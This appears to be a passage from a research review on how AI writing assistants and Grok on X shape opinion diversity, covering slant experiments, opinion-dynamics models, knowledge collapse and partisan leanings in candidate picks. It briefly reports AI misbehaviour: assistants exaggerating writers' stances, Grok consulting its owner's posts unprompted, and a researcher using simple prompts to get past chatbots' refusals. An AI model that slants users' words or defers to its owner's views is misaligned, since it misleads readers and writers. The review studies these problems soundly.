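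Personalised suggestions did not measurably change how much people sorted by opinion (assortativity) compared with having no AI. However, they increased the distance between the average opinions of different groups, and people sent up to 38% more messages. In the other AI sessions, messages became more positive and polite, including those people wrote themselves. Sending many messages was associated with more sorting by opinion, or with less if the messages were also friendly.

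This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that AI-written text can bring people into contact with other views. It concerns whom people talked to, not what they came to believe, since participants updated their stance in only 6.4% of cases. The comparison between the two kinds of suggestion is also somewhat lopsided, because Huq and colleagues prompted the individual version to reinforce the user's stance "even if it is divisive", which few companies would tell a writing assistant to do. The friendlier version still outperformed having no AI, so its benefit doesn't depend on that instruction.

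A more mixed group could still hear a narrower range of arguments. About 37% of messages in those sessions came from the same model, and its emphasis on common ground may have hidden real disagreements. If the model rewrote "rent control would cost my brother his building job" as "we all want affordable homes", a supporter of rent control might stay in the chat longer but learn less from it.

### Design choices that made a difference

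Assistants seem to distort posts much less when they work from more of the writer's own text. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, models given only a numerical rating changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales, and models given bullet points changed them by 10.2. With the writer's full paragraph, the average was 6.0 when the models were asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it. A platform could therefore reduce the distortion by asking users for a draft before offering help. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of slanted co-writing, uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

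Relying on users to catch the problem works less well. Röttger and colleagues told writers about likely distortions, such as AI's tendency to make opinions seem more extreme. Like the warnings about slanted suggestions, this had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

It seems to be easier to instruct an assistant to pursue a goal, good or bad, than to leave an opinion alone. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration, and the models that improved Twitter posts were slanted despite a similar instruction. But instructions that specify a direction can have a strong effect. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told one model to adopt increasingly conservative viewpoints, its slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. In the group chat, only the instructions behind the suggestions differed,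 and an audit of X's "Explain this post" button traced a slant to a single guideline.

Checking the output was more effective. In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues had the AI write several versions of each paragraph. Software trained on readers' ratings predicted what stance readers would see in each version, then selected the one closest to the stance they would see in the writer's own paragraph. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

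But writers preferred the AI's more faithful versions to their own paragraphs only 49% of the time, down from 59%, probably because the selection also removed some of the clarity and confidence they had liked. A company that judges a writing tool by how often people accept its drafts would have a reason to keep the exaggeration. Complaints are more likely to come from readers, and LinkedIn introduced its button for reporting "AI slop" when it withdrew its post improver.

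## Can a small slant in many posts move a whole population?

In one mathematical model, a small slant in AI-edited posts moves a population's average opinion by more than the slant itself, because readers carry the change into their own posts. This can happen only if people give more weight to what they read than to the opinions they started with. In other models, an AI learns from people who have already learned from it. These models show how small effects could grow, but the results depend heavily on numbers that researchers have mostly had to assume.

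The experiments on drafting and editing measured a change's effect only on a post's first readers. Some of those readers write their own posts, which an AI may also edit, so the effects could add up or fade.

### How opinions spread between people

In the simplest models of social influence, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of their own and their contacts' opinions. Under fairly general conditions, everyone eventually agrees, but *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) points out that real groups usually don't.

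In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model that allows for lasting disagreement. Everyone has an original opinion that never stops influencing them, and they keep mixing it with the opinions they see around them:

next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they see

λ (lambda) stands for stubbornness, the weight a person gives to their original opinion. Suppose opinions on rent control run from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour), and Maria starts at 0.2 with a λ of 0.3. If the posts she reads average 0.5, she moves to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41. In the next round she again mixes in her original 0.2, so she never fully adopts her contacts' view.

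The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the original opinion as private and the changing one as the opinion a person expresses. A shift in the model may therefore be a change in what people say rather than what they think. Researchers have checked the model against experiments and real events, including book club discussions and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. These groups discuss one question at length, which is unlike scrolling past strangers' posts.

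### An unseen neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI that alters each opinion, x, before anyone else sees it:

visible opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν (nu) is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is the weight given to the writer's own opinion. If m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7, a post at 0.2 appears as 0.3, and a post at 0.7 stays at 0.7. The same formula can describe an AI explanation that changes how readers understand a post.

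With a λ of 0.3, each person's next opinion is then 30% their original opinion, 56% their contacts' real opinions and 14% the AI's opinion of 0.7. The AI has the same effect as a hidden contact whom everyone shares and whose opinion never changes.

Suppose everyone in Maria's city uses this AI, and the average opinion starts at 0.45, slightly against rent control. Editing everybody's posts once would raise the average visible opinion by (1 − m) × (ν − 0.45) = 0.05. This is the one-off slant. Readers then respond to the edited posts:

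| Round | Average opinion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.450 | |
| 1 | 0.485 | +0.035 |
| 2 | 0.505 | +0.020 |
| 3 | 0.516 | +0.011 |
| Eventually | 0.530 | |

Each round's change is 56% as large as the one before, because people pass on part of what they absorbed in the previous round. By the second round, the average has crossed the midpoint.

Tsirtsis and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, then

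long-run shift = one-off slant × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so a slant of 0.05 produces a shift of 0.08. The multiplier is above 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which requires λ to be below 0.5 because m is less than 1. If λ were 0.6 in Maria's city, the multiplier would be about 0.6, and the average would settle at 0.48, still below the midpoint.

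The effect on the spread of opinions depends on who reads whom. Imagine that half the city starts at 0.2 and half at 0.7, with the same λ, m and ν as before. The formula gives these long-run gaps between the two camps:

| Whose posts people read | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only their own camp's | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The average rises from 0.45 to 0.53 whether people read everyone's posts or only those from their own camp. If they read everyone's, the AI moves both camps by the same amount. But the AI is the only shared influence on camps that read only their own posts, and it pulls the opponents towards the supporters. In this model, a shared slant makes people more alike mainly where they were in echo chambers.

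### Trying it on a real network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations without the simplest assumptions, on a network of 81,306 Twitter users and about 1.8 million follower links. Gemma 3 12B edited every post by a randomly chosen group of users, while the rest never used AI. The researchers estimated the effect of editing from the before-and-after posts in their own experiment, so they no longer had to assume it was linear. Opinions on each issue started at around 0.25 for opponents and 0.75 for supporters.

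On abortion, the average opinion began on the "against" side and became more favourable as more users adopted the AI. Topics with a larger editing slant generally had larger shifts, and networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. Across various levels of stubbornness and mixes of opinion, 60% adoption shifted long-run opinion by up to 8.9 times the one-off slant, compared with no adoption. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

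A large multiplier can still produce a small shift if the slant is small. If people in Maria's city had the AI edit only one post in five, the multiplier would rise from 1.6 to 2.1, but the one-off slant would fall to 0.01 and the average would move by just 0.02. We can therefore infer little from the figure of 8.9 about how far opinions moved unless we also know the slant.

In another version, people used AI less as their opinions became stronger. The average still moved towards the AI's side and, surprisingly, moved further when use dropped off more steeply. All these simulations apply the same averaging rule to simulated people on a real network, so they cannot test whether real people follow that rule.

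### When rare knowledge disappears

The AI in that model never changes, but real assistants learn from text that people and other AI systems have written. Knowledge collapse is the hypothesis that less common knowledge will be lost as people come to rely on AI that repeats the most common knowledge. Peterson (2024) simulated this in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, using 25 learners who contribute to a shared pool of knowledge.

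The model represents the true range of knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, learners can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for an AI's draw from the middle, or do neither. They earn more if their draw brings the shared pool of knowledge closer to the true curve. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that the pool it inherits contains everything there is to know.

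Peterson measured the distance between the pool and the true curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI's draws cost as much as the others, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

In the rent control debate, the cost of permits would be in the tail. A blogger could still find it in the city's planning records, and the discovery would be worth more because nobody else had made it. In the model, this incentive can prevent collapse. The faster people notice that rare knowledge is valuable, the more of it survives. Without new generations, the tails become thinner, but the loss doesn't keep getting worse.

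The main results are also for a very narrow AI, which omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. That would be about 45% of a normal curve. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Assistants' answers have become more varied since Peterson wrote, so the wider cut-off may now be more realistic.

A generation in the model can be a human generation or a step in a chain, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited Wikipedia pages. People can also be links in the chain. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without AI. The article passes on ChatGPT's choices, but software that detects AI text would not flag it.

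*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that even accurate advice could cause shared knowledge to collapse. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may raise the rent. If she works it out herself, she learns some housing law and may explain it to her neighbours online. If an assistant gives her the right answer, she saves time, but her neighbours learn nothing from her. In the model, shared knowledge can eventually vanish if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts to learn. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

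*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody measured how readily people cut back when building this model, and that its main version assumes AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated data in an extension of the model, where some knowledge survives even in the worst case.

*A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) cites a finding that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 16% in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. But Ghafouri also argues that AI could make knowledge from different fields easier to combine by putting it into a standard form. A bricklayer's experience with permits might then reach economists who would never have read his comment. Ghafouri thinks this depends on whether people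 question and rework the AI's output or simply accept it.

### When people mistake an echo for evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that makes people too confident. For example, residents might each gather some evidence about how much a rent cap reduces building, then tell an AI what they now believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The residents treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they become more confident. The AI picks up their extra confidence, and its next report makes them more confident still.

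Qiu and colleagues proved that the group locks in a false belief if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, both kinds of trust need only be slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. Below it, the group eventually finds the truth.

Having millions of users may not make the condition easy to meet, because an AI that learns from that many people presumably gives each of them very little weight. If it divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, lock-in would require each user to trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also doesn't show how far from the truth the group ends up, and a permanent error of half a percentage point would matter little to a city.

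The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their views. On all four topics, they converged near one extreme. But these agents may not be good substitutes for people. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that predicting such agents' opinions accurately requires a term for the agents' own bias, so some of the convergence could come from GPT-4.1 Nano's leanings rather than from the loop.

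Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

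Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides what it has learned from users, and people may use it for different tasks. The researchers also studied messages to a chatbot, and the variety in those may have little to do with the variety in what people post.

### Shared and personalised assistants

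Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, compare three kinds of assistant, though their model covers writing style and not opinions. Each writer has a preferred style and gives some weight, c, to the assistant's style. An assistant can stay fixed, learn from everyone's writing, or learn partly from each user's own writing. If c is 0.6 for everyone, their formulas give these results:

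| Assistant | Style that writers move towards | Difference between two writers that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | The assistant's original style | 40% |
| Shared and updated | An average of the users' preferred styles | 40% |
| Personalised, with two thirds of each update from the user's own writing | A blend of the user's style and the average | 67% |

Updating a shared assistant therefore changes which style people converge on, but not how closely they converge, provided everyone conforms equally. In simulations where some people conformed more than others, updating reduced diversity further. Full personalisation kept diversity about three times as high as no personalisation.

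The model also suggests why people might accept more uniformity than they would like. A writer who adopts the standard style gets clearer prose but makes everyone else's writing less distinctive. If people value that distinctiveness, each of them conforms more than would be best for the group.

Personalisation is a less attractive solution for opinions. An assistant that learned Maria's politics as well as her style might keep her different from her neighbours by repeating her own views to her. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising assistants would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

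### How realistic are the assumptions?

The amplification result depends most on how stubborn people are. In one of the 2020 Facebook experiments, seeing less like-minded content didn't measurably change people's attitudes, which suggests they may be too stubborn for a slant to be amplified. If that reflects a λ above 0.5, a slant in political posts would shrink as it spread. But people's priorities did shift in the experiment on X, and they may be less stubborn about a local question they have only just heard of.

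The formula also assumes that the AI influences everyone in the same way. In the version of Maria's city with two camps, the supporters start at 0.7, so editing doesn't change their first posts. The whole one-off slant comes from opponents' posts, and opponents have the most reason to reject the edits. If all of them rejected the edits, the shift would disappear in a city where people read only their own camp's posts. Where people read everyone's posts, about 0.03 of the 0.08 shift would remain, because the supporters drift below 0.7 and the AI then raises their posts. However, the writers Röttger and colleagues studied left most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged, so many opponents might not bother to reject the edits.

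Another problem is that readers in that study thought the AI versions expressed more extreme opinions. If editing moved one post from 0.2 to 0.1 and another from 0.8 to 0.9, the average would stay the same but the camps would look further apart. An unseen neighbour with one fixed opinion can't produce that pattern.

Nobody in the basic model argues against the AI. Suppose the city also had a newspaper that always argued for 0.2, and people gave it the same 14% weight as the AI, taking that weight from their contacts. The average would then stay at 0.45. Real campaigns, news and events could cancel a slant or add to it.

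Competing assistants could also cancel the shift if their slants differed enough. If half the posts went through an AI with a ν of 0.7 and half through one with a ν of 0.3, chosen regardless of the user's opinion, the long-run shift would fall from 0.08 to less than 0.02. But the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested had largely similar slants, so having more companies might change little.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether variety among models helps when they are trained on model output. They divided the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then retrained each group on its combined output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, and four models did best over the ten rounds as a whole. The researchers measured how well the models predicted human-written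 Wikipedia text, not the range of claims they made. The models also learned from separate text, while commercial models probably share much of their training data.

### What field data could show

Platforms have much of the data needed to test these models. A platform with an editing tool can estimate m and ν for each topic by comparing users' drafts with the posts they publish. The drafts themselves would be more revealing, because if opinions spread through edited posts, drafts should shift towards the AI's side before any AI edits them, even among people who never use the tool.

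Researchers could test this by randomising whole communities whose members mostly read each other. Randomising individuals would be a poor test, because people with and without the tool would read each other's posts. Some communities could get the usual editor and others one that checks whether a post's stance has changed. Researchers could then follow drafts and private survey answers for several months. A shift among non-users that grew larger than the one-off slant and then levelled off would support the amplification model. If the posts changed but non-users' drafts and survey answers didn't, the slant would not be spreading as the model predicts. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a platform for this reason.

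Testing for knowledge collapse would take years of data on whether rare claims keep disappearing or stabilise, and on how much less people investigate for themselves as assistants improve. To test for lock-in, Qiu and colleagues suggest experiments by AI companies, or a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. The most direct test would compare two otherwise identical copies of a model, only one of which has learned from its recent users.

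Thejaswi and colleagues propose following writers over time as they use fixed, updated and personalised assistants. If such a study also recorded the writers' opinions, it could show whether an assistant that preserves people's style also entrenches their views.

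## Who uses Grok on X, and who decides what it says?

In the last week of August 2025, people on X tagged Grok more than seven million times, mostly to find something out. Half of its public replies get at most a few dozen views. On factual claims, it agrees with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agree with each other. But one sentence in its instructions can slant its explanations of political posts, and the people who run X choose those instructions.

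Grok answers in public, so researchers can observe a real assistant in a social network, rather than the hypothetical one used in models of how opinions spread.

### What people ask

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months in which people could tag Grok in a thread. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads. People asked for general information in 37% of requests, asked Grok to check a claim in 18%, and asked for an opinion or help with a dispute in 13%. Politics was the most common subject, at 38%. More than three quarters of the users appeared only once in the sample, though a random sample will miss many repeat requests.

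In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues analysed a later sample of 41,735 exchanges, from August to November 2025. In 19%, users wanted support for their own side of an argument, and in 14% they debated with Grok itself. Some exchanges fitted more than one category. One user repeatedly asked Grok for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, and used the lists against an opponent. Another had Grok explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked how it applied to the people in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.

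Such users choose much of what Grok says. But Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy, and Grok often defended its answer when someone objected. In private conversations, by contrast, GPT-4o drifted towards its users' positions. The difference may be because X wants Grok to settle disputes in public.

### Many replies, few readers

Between August and November 2025, Grok answered about 62% of the requests it received and posted an average of 13,088 public replies an hour. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues sampled had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started those threads had a median of 39,304. In the earlier sample, Bobek and colleagues found that replies had a median of 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. People tend to tag Grok deep in a thread and several hours after it began, when most readers have left.

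The total is much larger than these medians suggest. The average reply had 147 views, because a small number of replies were widely read:

13,088 replies an hour × 24 hours × 147 views ≈ 46 million views a day

The less-read half of the replies, with at most 20 views each, can account for no more than 7% of this total. Any public influence Grok has must therefore come mostly from a minority of its replies, and a random sample of replies will reveal little about them. If someone tags Grok under Maria's post about rent control, the answer will probably reach a few dozen people, but an answer requested early under a senator's post on the same subject could reach many thousands.

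A view also means only that the reply appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. But neither study includes the explanations people get from the "Explain this post" button, because these open in a private window. That button may well matter more than the public replies, since anyone can press it without posting.

### How good are the fact-checks?

The largest study of Grok as a fact-checker is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which has appeared in several versions. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives figures from a later version. That version covers 1,555,275 requests in English, made between February and September 2025 to Grok or to Perplexity, a rival assistant that people could also tag on X.

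People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Republican and Democratic users alike were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both assistants more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of the study, based on 100 posts, reported agreement rates of 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. Some papers still quote that earlier result, which is less favorable to Grok.

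Grok therefore did about as well as could be expected on this measure, but the measure is weak. The professionals disagreed about roughly four posts in ten, so many of the claims must have been vague, partly true or hard to check. An assistant could agree with the professionals as often as they agree with each other and still make worse mistakes on the clear cases. Grok also answers far more questions than any fact-checker, so a weakness on one subject can appear in thousands of threads.

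Grok seems to be weak at fact-checking breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok's fact-checks were sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted each other. Early in a war, there may be little reliable reporting for Grok to find, and many of the posts it can search are rumours.

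Grok also gives readers little help in checking its answers. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. However, a separate check using Perplexity's search model mostly supported Grok's verdicts. The model judged several hundred of the same posts and, when it could reach a verdict, agreed with 84% of those Grok had called true and 80% of those Grok had called false.

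In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, reading the fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

Grok may also make it safer to correct people. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that used Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the self-written corrections and none of those that used Grok. The sample is small, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is milder than telling someone they are wrong. The study also didn't count insults aimed at Grok, and Mei and colleagues found many of those. Still, if Grok makes people who fear arguments more willing to question a claim, more of them may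 take part in public discussion.

### Is Grok replacing Community Notes?

X already had a system for correcting posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections, which appear under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. Participation fell after Grok arrived. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project participation without it. In the three months after the launch, there were significantly fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected.

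This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Grok was the cause. A projection from three months of data attributes to Grok the effects of everything else that changed in the spring of 2025, and the earlier months included a presidential inauguration, which probably gave volunteers more to correct. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in the number of notes people proposed, and suspect that assistants are a substitute for notes, but they say their paper doesn't show a causal effect. Volunteers may also be getting tired. One study found signs of fatigue among them, and one of its co-authors points out in a second Indicator article that about 90% of notes never appear in public.

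Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no less likely to end up with a helpful note, after accounting for factors such as popularity and topic. This is evidence against the idea that volunteers skip a post because Grok has already dealt with it. But every post in the sample had at least one request to Grok, so the researchers couldn't compare them with posts where nobody had asked. They also couldn't detect volunteers who had quit the programme.

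Grok and Community Notes overlap little. Only 3.3% of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had a visible note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every such post. In the 2025 sample, Grok usually replied within three minutes of a request, while the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post.

Grok can also confirm that a post is true. Of its clear verdicts on posts, 51% were "true". Volunteers had written 2,981 Community Notes vouching for posts in the same sample, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear publicly. If Grok displaced Community Notes, readers would get quick answers and confirmation of some accurate posts. But the corrections they saw would be written by a single company's model, without approval from people on opposing sides.

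### One sentence in the instructions

X has published the instructions that Grok receives when someone presses "Explain this post", so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce and test the feature. They chose 78 Twitter posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. A version of Grok 4.1 with access to the web and X explained each post five times. Each explanation contained three single-sentence claims, and GPT-5.4 classified all 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

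When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The guideline on context and backstory made the claims more neutral, and the one on scientific studies made them less neutral. The slant came from the third guideline, "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about an unpopular opinion. Including this guideline increased the gap in support by 20 points, and without it the researchers found no significant slant in either direction.

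The guideline doesn't mention abortion, conservatives or any policy. It presumably favours the pro-life side because the model treats the pro-choice position as mainstream. On an issue where the model treats a conservative position as mainstream, the guideline might favour the liberal side, but the audit covered only abortion. The audit also tested Grok through the developer interface, and the live button may behave differently. The study didn't measure how readers interpreted Grok's answers.

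Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that a platform can slant millions of explanations with a few words, without retraining the model. It can remove the slant just as easily. Outsiders could trace it only because X had published the text.

Grok also rarely opposed a post from either side, a pattern in these results that received less attention. People on X mostly follow accounts they agree with, so someone who uses the button on those accounts' posts will mainly get neutral background or further support for their own side. Someone who uses it on an opponent's post will often get reasons to take the post seriously. The button could therefore reinforce an echo chamber or weaken it, depending on which posts puzzle people enough to want an explanation.

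### The owner's opinions

Musk's influence on Grok can also be less direct. In July 2025, soon after Grok 4 was released, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that when someone asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for those of Musk or the company. If this explanation is right, Grok consulted Musk's posts without being told to, because it had inferred whose product it was. xAI then changed Grok's instructions.

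The episode still comes up in American politics. Vice President JD Vance says the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance seems to make an exception for Musk, the one owner who has been caught doing it. On X, people accuse Grok of obeying Musk and also of being captured by the left or the mainstream media, often after it rejects a conspiracy theory. Complaints from both sides don't show that an assistant is neutral, since people also complain about correct answers.

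### Forced to pick a candidate

The clearest evidence of a partisan split comes from Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University. In October 2026, it asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the American midterm elections, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times for each of 479 races. This table is calculated from the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

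| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures, that GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time, leave out refusals and other candidates. As shares of all answers, they fall to 75% and 66%, still a large difference between two similar products. The models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races. Their choices also depended little on how a district leaned. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT preferred the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok preferred the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

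OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the developer interface and demanded a recommendation, and that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair point, since the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. The interface can matter in other ways too. An early version of the study by Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the developer interface than as a bot on X.

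But the refusals don't remove the models' underlying leanings. Parikh later used simple prompts to get around the refusals, and the apps then made largely the same recommendations, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. Parikh also argues that the leanings could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Many people might ask a chatbot that, even though few will tell it to choose their senator.

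Much of Grok's preference seems to come from its search results. Its searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%, along with nonpartisan sites. In a later test, Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because this test changed both the question and the access to search, it can't show how much each contributed.

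The sources don't show who is responsible, either. The model writes its own search queries, a search engine ranks the results, and the company can add instructions to both. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers noticed additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. An outsider who sees only the final answer can't tell which of these led to the Republican appearing in it.

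Grok looked like the most neutral assistant in a different test, run by the company Vetto. A simulated user pressed several models to take a side over conversations of 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged whether they had stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57% and GPT-5.5 34%. Vetto tested older versions than Convovo did, and it acknowledges that its judges may have political biases. The two results can both be true, because Vetto measured how well a model resists pressure to take a side, while Convovo measured which side it takes when it has to choose one.

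### Could rival assistants divide the public?

A shared slant tends to make people's views more alike, but rival assistants with opposite slants could polarize them if people choose the one that suits their politics.

There are signs that people choose chatbots that share their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In an experiment with 293 Americans, people chose between them after seeing examples of the news outlets each one used. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most moderates also chose the left-leaning bot.

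On factual questions, the choice made little difference. Across this experiment and another in which 412 people used both bots, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about one point on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. The bots also persuaded people who disagreed with their politics. The main exception was that when people considered a bot politically distant, its correct verdicts raised their trust less in true headlines that were awkward for their own side. Wrong verdicts were also persuasive. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about a point.

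Both bots were right at least 80% of the time, which helps explain why they didn't polarize people. The researchers had told both, whatever their slant, to consult professional fact-checking sites where possible. Grok and Perplexity had no such shared rule on X, but they still gave the same rating to 53% of the posts that both had checked, and directly contradicted each other on 14%.

However, no fact-check can settle disagreements about candidates and policies. The formula from the rent control example can show how rival assistants might affect these disagreements. Suppose one assistant argues for 80 out of 100 and the other for 20, and each person moves a fifth of the way towards the one they use. Suppose also that supporters choose between the assistants as the liberals did in the experiment, and opponents as the conservatives did. The table shows the gap between the two camps' average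 opinions.

| Distance at the start | Everyone uses one assistant | Rivals, chosen as in the experiment | Rivals, everyone chooses their own side's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| 20 points | 16 | 22 | 28 |

In a long-running dispute where the camps start 60 points apart, rival assistants still bring people together, though less than a shared assistant would, because over a third of opponents use the other side's assistant and it pulls them towards the middle. In a new dispute, where the camps have barely formed, the same assistants push people apart because their answers differ more than people's views do. So if rival assistants divide the public, the damage may be greatest on questions that aren't yet partisan, such as a city's first vote on rent control.

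These numbers hold only if the assistants argue for their side in ordinary use. The experiment that compared ordinary conversations with deliberative polls found no reliable difference between the effects of Grok and other models, so the real difference between them may be much smaller than it appears in a forced choice.

The table also assumes that people listen equally to either assistant, which the experiment by Renault and colleagues gives some reason to doubt. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which wasn't the case for Perplexity. If people completely ignored the other side's assistant, the distances in the third column would rise from 54 to 60 and from 22 to 26, nearly what they would be if nobody had ever tried that assistant.

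## How can a feed be ranked to show more varied perspectives?

Platforms can make a feed more varied by penalising posts that repeat each other, promoting posts that opposing camps both approve of, or letting users choose a different ranking. In two large experiments on real feeds, new rankings made Americans slightly less hostile to the other party, with little or no change in the time they spent on the platforms. But the main results concern people's feelings rather than the range of arguments they saw.

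### Penalising repetition

X's main ranking model doesn't check whether posts repeat each other. Diversity reranking adds that check after the scoring. The classic method is maximal marginal relevance, which *CAViaR* (2023), a paper on video recommendations, credits to Carbonell and Goldstein. The software picks posts one at a time, and each time it takes the post with the highest value:

value = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to a post already chosen

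Here λ is the weight given to relevance, from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 0.7 and three posts are competing for places in one reader's feed. Nothing has been chosen yet, so the most relevant post goes first. The software then compares the other two with it:

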